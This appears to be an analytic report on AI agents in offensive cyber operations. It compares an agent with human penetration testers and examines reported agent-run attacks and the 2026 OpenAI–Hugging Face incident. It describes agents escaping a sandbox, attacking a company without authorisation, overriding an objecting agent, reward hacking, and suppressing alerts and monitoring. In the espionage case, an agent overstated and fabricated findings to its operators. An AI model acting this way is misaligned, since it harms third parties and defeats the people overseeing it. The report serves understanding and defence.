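|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
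| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS and devised the scoring, but the result hardly depends on their formula, because this version came second on severity and third on both complexity and the number of valid findings. The winner had studied the network from outside before getting access to the study's equipment, so the agent may have been closer to first place than its score indicates.

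The other agents did much worse. Two refused the task and a third stalled early, so all three found nothing. ARTEMIS used the same models as the two that refused, but it never refused. Whether a model refused therefore depended on the software around it, so built-in refusals are a weak safeguard by themselves.

The study had only ten people and two ARTEMIS runs, too few for meaningful statistical tests. Its models are also more than a year old. The ranking is best read as an early sign that agents could compete with professionals.

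### False alarms and the price of a finding

The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid. The better version of ARTEMIS got 2 of its 11 findings wrong, and the GPT-5 version got 5 of 11 wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

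The scoring formula has no deduction for false findings, but they create work for the university because somebody has to investigate them. The evidence attached to each finding therefore matters a lot when nearly half the findings may be wrong.

People and agents also missed different things. ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because reaching it required a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS could not handle well. But ARTEMIS found a serious flaw on an old server that no professional had tested properly, because their browsers refused to open its page. It could also follow up to eight leads at once, while one professional noted a promising server and never went back to it. The best professionals used one finding to get further in, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report what it found and move on.

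The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It was weaker at recognising what deserved attention than at following it up. A human tester could therefore help the agent by suggesting where to look, just as the agent can help the tester.

The study's best-known cost figure, $18 an hour compared with $60 for a professional, is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Dividing the cost of ten hours by the number of valid findings gives a fairer comparison.

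| Tester | Cost per hour | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $18 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | $59 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional | $60 | 6.9 | $87 |

The last column is only approximate because the professional's rate is based on an average American salary, not the $2,000 that participants received. The column also counts critical and trivial flaws equally.

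The table leaves out the cost of supervision. A researcher watched every agent session live, and a member of the university's IT department watched the network for trouble. The researchers could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. If an agent needed one person watching full-time at $60 an hour, the cheaper ARTEMIS would cost $78 an hour, more than a professional working alone would. The study's monitors were trained computer science students, who were presumably paid less than that.

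The agents were monitored, and nobody saw one leave the permitted systems or do anything unsafe. That is reassuring about those runs, but they didn't test whether the monitors would have noticed a dangerous step in time.

### What changes outside a test

A real intruder has to worry about being caught. In both kinds of test, people had removed much of that worry.

| | Zero Energy | University study |
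|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Automated controls, but no team responding | Staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked |
| Target | A purpose-built network with no cloud systems or real users | A real network, with an agreed list of subnets and a student account |
| Time | Median of 15 to 43 hours for a successful run | Ten hours counted, where most professional tests last one to two weeks |
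| Comparison with people | None | Ten professionals |

The missing defenders probably make the biggest difference. Zero Energy doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. A 15-hour run would give a security team time to intervene if an alarm went off and somebody recognised the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues for tests with active defenders, because models may soon solve all the others.

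Limited budgets, by contrast, make agents look weaker. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and scores were still rising at that limit. In a separate set of shorter tasks, it allowed only 2.5 million tokens, and estimated in February 2026 that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Without that limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a figure. GPT-5.6 Sol might likewise have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

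AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' abilities, since a larger budget or better instructions could only reveal more. But the models might do worse against a company whose staff were actively defending against the attack.

Permitted tests also differ from real attacks in having people ready to stop the agent, a safeguard that attackers will not reproduce. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August after agents went outside their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Zero Energy ran with no internet access.

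### Giving defenders the model first

If an agent can find weaknesses faster than people can, it matters who gets to use it first. Csernatoni and Pawlak explain that Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Mythos Preview to the public because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

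Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations at the start. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added 150 organisations in fifteen countries.

The argument for this approach is that flaws can remain usable for years. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, cites RAND research that found attacks using secret flaws stayed useful for 6.9 years on average. A defender who finds and repairs such a flaw first prevents future attackers from using it. Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser alone, though their severity was not public.

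Defenders need a head start because repairs take time. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* describes the convention that researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. That would leave time for two to four 90-day cycles. A well-run software company could repair a good deal in that time, but a hospital that installs patches once a year probably could not.

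Other models soon caught up with Anthropic's Mythos models. By May, GPT-5.5 had equalled Mythos Preview's original score on The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a model from June. Kimi's developer published its weights in November, so nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

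Tuncdogan had predicted this in general terms, arguing that tools like Mythos would spread. His commentary compares Mythos to the hacking tools of the 2000s, which both attackers and defenders adopted until the tools became ordinary. On that view, most of the danger comes before defenders catch up, which is a reason to let them start early and not to rely on restricted access for long.

It is hard to tell whether the head start worked. In September, Martin reported record patching and no matching rise in attacks. Glasswing may have contributed to both, but attackers may also have been slow to adopt the new models. Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders", which would require organisations to install patches about as fast as agents find flaws. The NCSC's account of why defence is slow gives little reason to expect that soon.

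A more lasting objection is that defenders do not control their access to the model. They cannot use it unless they are in the programme, and even then they can lose it. In June, a US export-control order led Anthropic to cut off all customers from two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reported that access returned on 1 July, but a defender in another country could have done nothing to speed that up. Tuncdogan adds that a government using a foreign company's model may have to reveal secret source code and plans of its systems.

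OpenAI has since tried a less restrictive form of the same idea. It released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with cyber safeguards. It also offers approved security users a version that refuses fewer requests, and continues to monitor those users. This gives more defenders access, but OpenAI still decides who counts as a defender.

Tuncdogan recommends that Britain use the best commercial models for less sensitive work and run open or British models on its own computers for the rest. Kimi makes that more practical. It is cheap and no company can switch it off, which is worrying when attackers use it, but a defender would also want those qualities in a tool for testing a power station.

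## Two reported attacks: one with human approvals, one without

Attackers also use agents against organisations that never agreed to be tested. Two reported attacks differ mainly in how much people decided. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In an operation that Google reported a year later, software found weaknesses and exploited them without human approval.

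### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it banned the group's accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations.

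Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as examining systems and sorting stolen data, and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. In a shorter summary with the same title, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The full report explains what people decided.

| Decision | What the agent supplied | What people decided |
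|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Which organisation to attack |
| Moving from looking to breaking in | A report on the weaknesses it had found | Whether to go ahead |
| Going further with stolen passwords | A list of accounts and what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | The data, sorted by value to an intelligence service | What to take and what to keep |

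The campaign therefore combined two of the arrangements from the payroll example. The agent needed approval at a few points and worked largely unattended between them.

In one of Anthropic's two examples, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the longer reviews went with the longer tasks, people worked about 3–6% as long as the agent did. Anthropic's estimate for the whole campaign is higher, at 10–20% of the effort, probably because it also covers choosing targets and setting up.

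### Decision support for an attacker

At each approval point, the operator was in much the same position as an analyst with an AI assistant. The agent had gathered the evidence, written it up and recommended a next step, and the operator could accept or refuse. The agent kept records throughout the campaign, so one operator could take over from another or resume after a break. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams, who could have read the same records.

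According to Anthropic, the agent frequently overstated its findings to the operators and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This is hard to reconcile with reviews that lasted a few minutes. The operators may have checked the work at other times, or they may have approved steps based on reports they had barely read. Automation bias led professional analysts in Bono's phishing trial to make the second mistake, and there is no obvious reason why spies would not make it too.

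A false claim usually does less harm to an attacker than to a defender, though. An operator learns that a claim about a password is false as soon as the agent tries to log in, but an analyst who believes a false claim that an alert is harmless may never find out.

### The operation Google reported in 2026

The second account is the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which Google's Threat Intelligence Group published on 16 November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe the attack was the first in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion with no human in the loop.

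The analysts found the system, which they named exploit_agent, on a server its operators had left exposed. It combined several agents and language models to work on flaws in popular web software that the makers had just patched but many sites had not yet fixed. It automatically launched any attack it produced. The server also held stolen data, which suggested that the victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

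Google named no group or state. It linked the operation to Russian speakers because of Russian-language comments in the code. One of these, in a configuration file, was an instruction to put the "auto-exploitation" keys "right here, not in the chat" (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The comments are reasonable evidence that somebody involved reads Russian, but people in many countries do. An attacker can also copy someone else's code, or plant comments to mislead investigators.

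The system left many traces for investigators, as agents that run without restrictions do. According to Riley, this makes such tools easier to detect for now.

The noise also suggests how the operators managed without the checking that Anthropic had thought necessary. A language model's false claims matter less when software can test them by trying the attack, because a failed attempt only adds a log entry. Chismon, of Britain's NCSC, saw this as an advantage for attackers. False claims persisted in 2026. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

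### What people still chose

People had made several decisions before exploit_agent attacked anyone. They built or obtained the system, connected it to language models, supplied the keys, set it to attack automatically and chose what kind of software it should watch. One of the scripts on the server removed rival attackers' footholds, so the operators evidently wanted exclusive access to their victims' systems.

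It is less clear who, if anyone, chose to target France. Riley reads the victim data as a sign of the operator's interests. But a system that attacks every site with a certain flaw will find more victims where the flawed software is popular, so the pattern could also have arisen without anyone picking a country.

| Decision | 2025 espionage campaign | 2026 operation |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system and connect the models | People | People |
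| Choose the victims | People, by name | Unclear |
| Choose the weakness to use | Agent | Agent |
| Launch the attack | Person approves | Agent |
| Decide which data to take and keep | Person approves | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because Google claimed less than some of the coverage suggests. In the sentence Otto quotes, Google says only that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which means finding a way in and using it. That leaves open whether a person or an agent decided what to steal afterwards. A person presumably decided what to do with the stolen data.

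The phrase "no human in the loop" also leaves open whether anyone was watching. Nobody had to approve an attack, but an operator could have followed the results on the server and switched the system off. That arrangement, called a human on the loop, differs from leaving the system unattended for weeks.

### How far to trust the two accounts

Both companies sell AI and gain if customers decide they need it to defend themselves. In its report, Anthropic recommends that security teams experiment with AI for defence. On the same day as its threat report, Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presented the report's findings alongside a product called Google AI Threat Defense.

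The accounts can be accurate despite the commercial interest behind them. Anthropic was admitting that its own product had helped spies break into government agencies, which is bad publicity. It justified continuing to release such models by saying that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and that its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. The argument is plausible, but a company selling the model would be expected to make it.

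Security researchers outside Anthropic objected that nobody else could check its account. The company named no victims and did not publicly explain why it blamed the Chinese state. It also published no indicators of compromise, which are the addresses, file names and other traces that let defenders search their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic says it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with the affected organisations. This may have helped those who received it, but everyone else still cannot check the account.

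Anthropic also misstated the agent's speed. Its summary first said that the agent had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The corrected rate is roughly a thousand times lower. This weakens part of the company's argument, because its full report treats the pace as proof that the agent was working autonomously. A few requests per second is too fast for a person at a keyboard, but ordinary scanning software has worked faster than that for decades without making any decisions. Anthropic had better evidence that outsiders could not see, such as large amounts of stolen data going into the model and relatively little text coming out. That fits an agent that was sorting the data by itself, not explaining it to someone.

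Another weakness of the 80–90% figure is that Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. For example, if it saw 85 hours of work by the agent and signs of 15 hours by people, the agent's share would appear to be 85%. If people also spent 35 hours building the system and planning where Anthropic could not see, the agent's share would be 85 out of 135 hours, or 63%, which is still most of the work.

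Google's evidence, by contrast, came from the attackers' server, which held the program, its settings and the victims' data. This is strong evidence of what the system was built to do and that the operators had real victims, but weaker evidence that every victim was compromised without human involvement, because the server also held other tools that a person could have used.

Some independent support has come from government agencies, which have no product to sell. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports a bulletin in which Italy's national incident response team said it had seen AI-directed agents, working in parallel without human input, break into a large number of systems within a few hours. The bulletin makes Google's general claim easier to believe, though it does not confirm either company's case.

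### Four kinds of "first"

Anthropic called its case the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention". Google's case a year later was also a first. Both can be right, because "substantial" allows for the four to six human decisions in Anthropic's case, while Google's definition allows none. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Anthropic's 2025 case more modestly, as the first publicly reported large-scale "AI-assisted" operation. Their wording reflects that humans were in charge, while Anthropic's emphasises how much work the agent did.

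In May 2026, Google reported the first attack program that it believed a criminal had developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw. The criminal had planned to use it on many victims at once, and Google thinks it may have prevented the attack. A person, rather than the AI, was going to decide when to use the program.

In a case from September, an attacker who wanted money gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of instructions for agents, ITPro reports. In less than six hours, the agents planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. Yet Google said in the same edition of its report that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks used against real targets, according to Riley.

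In both September and November, a person set up the system and software did the rest. The difference seems to be that the September attacker started one particular campaign, whereas exploit_agent ran continuously and began a new attack whenever a new patch gave it an opening. This difference matters because nobody had to decide when exploit_agent would attack. A reader told only that agents had attacked "autonomously" could not tell which of the two had happened.

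WannaCry spread in 2017 without anyone approving each step, so neither case would be first if autonomy meant only that. But WannaCry followed fixed instructions and used the same flaw everywhere, while the systems of 2025 and 2026 chose their actions according to what they found. Google's "first" also doesn't cover the OpenAI agent that hacked the platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, because that agent was not working for an attacker.

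A description of an attack would be more useful if it left out the word "first" and listed who chose the target, who approved the break-in, who chose the data and whether anyone was watching. Anthropic's report covers the first three in some detail. The published accounts of Google's case are clear only about who approved the break-in.

### Switzerland's count

Two cases that companies chose to publish cannot show how common such attacks are. The closest thing to a national count comes from Switzerland. On 24 November 2026, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre confirmed its first reports of attacks with AI agents. In *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the agency said that every such attack it knew of had succeeded.

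Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the first figures in an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports five confirmed attacks, four of which succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecoms suppliers, and two of those three succeeded. There were no major outages. Neither the agency nor SRF explained why one attack now counted as a failure.

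The count changed again on 2 December, when Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reported that agents had attacked ten institutions, with three successes.

| Type of institution | Attacked | Broken into |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonal authorities | 6 | 1 |
| IT service providers | 1 | 1 |
| Educational institutions | 1 | 1 |
| Financial companies | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **3** |

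The number of successful attacks fell from four to three even though the total number of attacks rose, so the agency must have reclassified a case or changed what it was counting. For example, the earlier figures may have counted break-ins and the later ones institutions. Until the agency explains the change, the success rate could be anything from 30% to 80%, and neither figure is a reliable guide to the danger. Organisations are also more likely to notice and report successful attacks, which pushes the rate up. Small and medium-sized companies had come forward voluntarily, so others may not have reported attacks.

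It is also hard to know whether an agent was responsible. The University of Lugano has said publicly that it was a victim. Intruders took data on about 8,000 users in mid-November, and the university's operations director told SRF that its logs suggested an automated attack because the intruder had opened all the files at the same time. This indicates automation, but an ordinary script can also open many files at once. The director spoke only of what had apparently happened, so the university may have better evidence.

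The Swiss cases also do not show how many attackers let their agents act without human approval. The NCSC describes attacks "with the assistance of an AI agent", using tools that search for weaknesses and plan their own next steps. An operator could run such a tool with approvals, as the 2025 group did, or without them. The figures therefore show that attacks with agents had spread beyond a few famous cases by late 2026, but not that attacks like the one Google described were common.

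The British NCSC also reported "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, according to The Hacker News. Martin's report in September had found no such rise. The Swiss agency found that the number of attack agents reachable on the internet had almost doubled since October. That number counts available tools, many of which may belong to security professionals who use them for permitted tests.

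According to Netzwoche, Schütz expects attacks to become faster and more intense but does not expect an "apocalypse". Raphael Reischuk, who helped to found the country's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity, thinks that companies underestimate the risk and that a bigger wave is coming. The Swiss evidence consists of ten cases with a disputed success rate, so it is compatible with either view.

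### What defenders lose, and what they gain

Approvals slow an attacker down. If the agent finds the payroll server at two in the morning and needs permission to break in, it may have to wait until its operator wakes up, which gives the company's analyst several hours to notice that someone has been looking around. An agent that needs no permission could copy the salary files before the analyst reads the alert.

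Approvals also limit how many organisations a group can attack. Suppose each campaign needs five approvals of ten minutes each. Thirty targets would then take 25 hours of human review, which is manageable. Three thousand targets would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's full-time work for one person. Without approvals, the number of targets depends mainly on how much computing the attacker can afford, so it becomes worthwhile to attack small organisations that would not have justified an operator's time.

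Google calls the spread of these tools a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. Companies therefore have less time to patch. The Swiss agency now tells them to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release. That first day is the right period to worry about with a system like exploit_agent, which works from new patches. Many organisations take far longer to patch, for the political reasons Chismon described. They can still follow the agency's other advice, which includes connecting fewer systems to the internet and requiring more than a password to log in.

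Defenders gain from the noise, at least for now. The Italian bulletin warns that each of an agent's actions looks like normal traffic, but a thousand normal-looking requests in a minute are not normal. The Italian team recommends looking at where requests come from, how often they arrive, how much data moves and in what order things happen. Detection helps only if defenders respond quickly, however. Riley describes a late-summer campaign whose operators probably built their attacks with language models. In one intrusion, they gained control of the victim's whole network within minutes.

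Not every attacker will want to give up human approvals. For attackers, as for defenders, an agent should act alone when waiting would do them more harm than a mistake. A criminal who attacks thousands of websites loses almost nothing by being noticed on one of them, but a spy who hopes to stay inside a ministry for years could lose the whole operation through one conspicuous mistake. That may be why the espionage group required human approval at the important points and the operators of exploit_agent did not. This difference may not last, since Google also reported that a group linked to China was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage.

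Defenders may also lose the help of AI companies. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign and ban the accounts because the group was using Anthropic's model. Exploit_agent used some commercial models, but it also used models running on its operators' own computers, which AI companies can't cut off.

### Attribution and responsibility

Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as the hours they work, the mistakes they repeat and the victims they prefer. An agent works at all hours, and if it runs on a public tool, it shares its habits with everyone else who uses that tool. The Swiss agency does not know who was behind its cases.

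Some clues remain, but they come from the preparation rather than the attack. In Google's case, the evidence of Russian speakers came from a settings file. Keys for commercial models may also lead investigators to an account and a payment, though attackers can use stolen keys. Google found these clues because the operators had left their server exposed, a mistake more careful operators would avoid.

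Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that identity, authorship and accountability become harder to trace when a few people run many agents. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. About 17,000 people soon had more than 1.5 million agent accounts there, an average of nearly 90 each. If an investigator traced an attack to one of these accounts, they would still have to find out who ran it and whether that person had asked for the attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that existing security frameworks are built around human adversaries and identifiable operators, and will be hard to apply to systems that run continuously.

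Removing human approvals affects what an operator knows about each attack more than whether the operator is to blame. In the 2025 campaign, somebody read a report about a particular organisation and approved breaking into it. A record of that approval would be strong evidence of intent. The people behind exploit_agent may never have heard of a given victim, but they set up a system to break into other people's websites, so they could hardly claim that a break-in was an accident.

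Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody wanted the damage. If a system built to rob entertainment sites also disabled a hospital's website, its operators could truthfully say that they had not chosen the hospital. But they would still have chosen to run the system without an approval step that could have prevented the harm. A government might make the same excuse about an agent run by its intelligence service, and whether to accept that excuse is partly a question of international law.

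## The Hugging Face incident: agents attacking without authorisation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had not consented, as the owner does in a penetration test. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack the company, so the incident also differs from one in which a criminal deliberately uses an agent to break in.

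The agents got outside their test environment and reached the public internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated independently, found that 1,206 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that over 700 took part in the attack (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*). An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

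### What people delegated, and what the agents did with it

OpenAI had told the agents to solve ExploitGym, a collection of 898 capture-the-flag tasks, each built around a weakness in a specific piece of software. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking. It had therefore authorised the agents to attack, but only the software in the task.

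Some agents recognised that limit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and noted that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another described its attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but then added "Yet goal solution."

The agents asked one another for permission. When one told the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, others waited for its go-ahead. The agent that had objected to real harm also paused, and then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles the approval step that companies use to control agents, except that no person took part and the agent giving approval had no more authority than the one waiting for it.

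Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the model's behaviour, so the agents' notes are imperfect evidence. But they show that some agents could correctly work out whether they had authority, and that this wasn't enough to stop the attack.

OpenAI calls the actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Its explanation begins with reward hacking during training, in which an agent that finds an illegitimate route to a high score can earn the same reward as one that does the task properly. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing had increased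 during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The test also gave agents little reason to stop. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

Most of the agents already had the right flag by then, because they had found a way to cheat. But they had read about the test online and believed that the scoring program would check whether they had found the flag by the intended method. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the flag. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

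All this supports OpenAI's claim that nobody intended the attack, but people can foresee a result they don't intend. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, quoted by Muncaster, objected that the AI did not "lower the guardrails, or decide it was safe to keep running", which were decisions that people made.

Lowering the guardrails was partly defensible, because a test of maximum ability has to switch off the filters that block attacks. OpenAI also instructs its commercial agents to stay within bounds and has a second model review their riskier actions. It is less clear why the test had to leave out these safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some experiments.

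### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The dates below come from its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
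| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs |
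| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI's role became public | OpenAI published its first account |

The alert on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. The monitoring worked, and the responders correctly identified the source. They also recognised that agents were using the internal service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. OpenAI had a human on the loop, who let the agents continue. The company now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

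Hugging Face cut the agents off before OpenAI knew they were there. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's own timeline. The first action the company recovered took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and it ended their access on 13 July. It counted about 17,600 actions. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

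The published accounts disagree about when the activity began, mostly because they include different events. According to OpenAI's report, agents tried to fetch material from Hugging Face on 8 July, a day before the first action that Hugging Face recovered. California says in its lawsuit that the attack lasted about two and a half days, which fits only the time inside the production systems. OpenAI's agents first used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May. OpenAI reports that on 13 and 26 May, agents doing other work used login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online. It has no evidence that the 26 May episode was connected to the July attack.

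The incident affected other organisations too. The agents stored stolen material in somebody's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, though Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

### Pauses, and what a 35-second halt can do

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune reports that the company also introduced a rule requiring automated monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the agents.

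On 20 September, another model evaded its network restrictions during an information-retrieval task and reached a public chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. That was far quicker than in July, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

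OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also abandoned the training run involved, even though the model's reward had already penalised escapes of this kind. During the pause it delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks, a trait that had also helped to cause the July attack. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

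OpenAI described its longer-term changes on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet anyway, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

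The 35 seconds start with the order, so the full delay is longer:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + 35 seconds

If noticing and deciding take 30 minutes each, the limits in the August rule, the halt itself is only about 1% of the delay. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four to five days, an average of 150 to 190 an hour. At that average rate, the agents would take at least 150 actions before the halt began and one or two during it.

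A fast halt is most useful while an agent is still some way from doing serious harm. In July, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems about two days after the first action that the company recovered. An order to halt at any point in those two days could have prevented the worst of the damage, and it would have mattered little whether the order took effect in 35 seconds or 35 minutes.

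A manual halt fails if nobody orders it. An automatic stop avoids that problem, but only for activity that the monitors detect. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI disclosed another weakness in early October: agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already done. The agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers, and stolen credentials keep working until somebody changes them. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. Finding everything that needs to be stopped takes time. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's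 family, but they then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

Cutting off internet access is a better safeguard in one respect, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't supposed to have internet access either, so the isolation has to withstand a model's attempts to escape it. OpenAI says its strongest models now continually test this isolation.

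The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill requires companies to report only certain serious events, and only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack, but that attack came from a structured test, so the bill apparently wouldn't have required OpenAI to report it.

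### Anthropic's models on real websites

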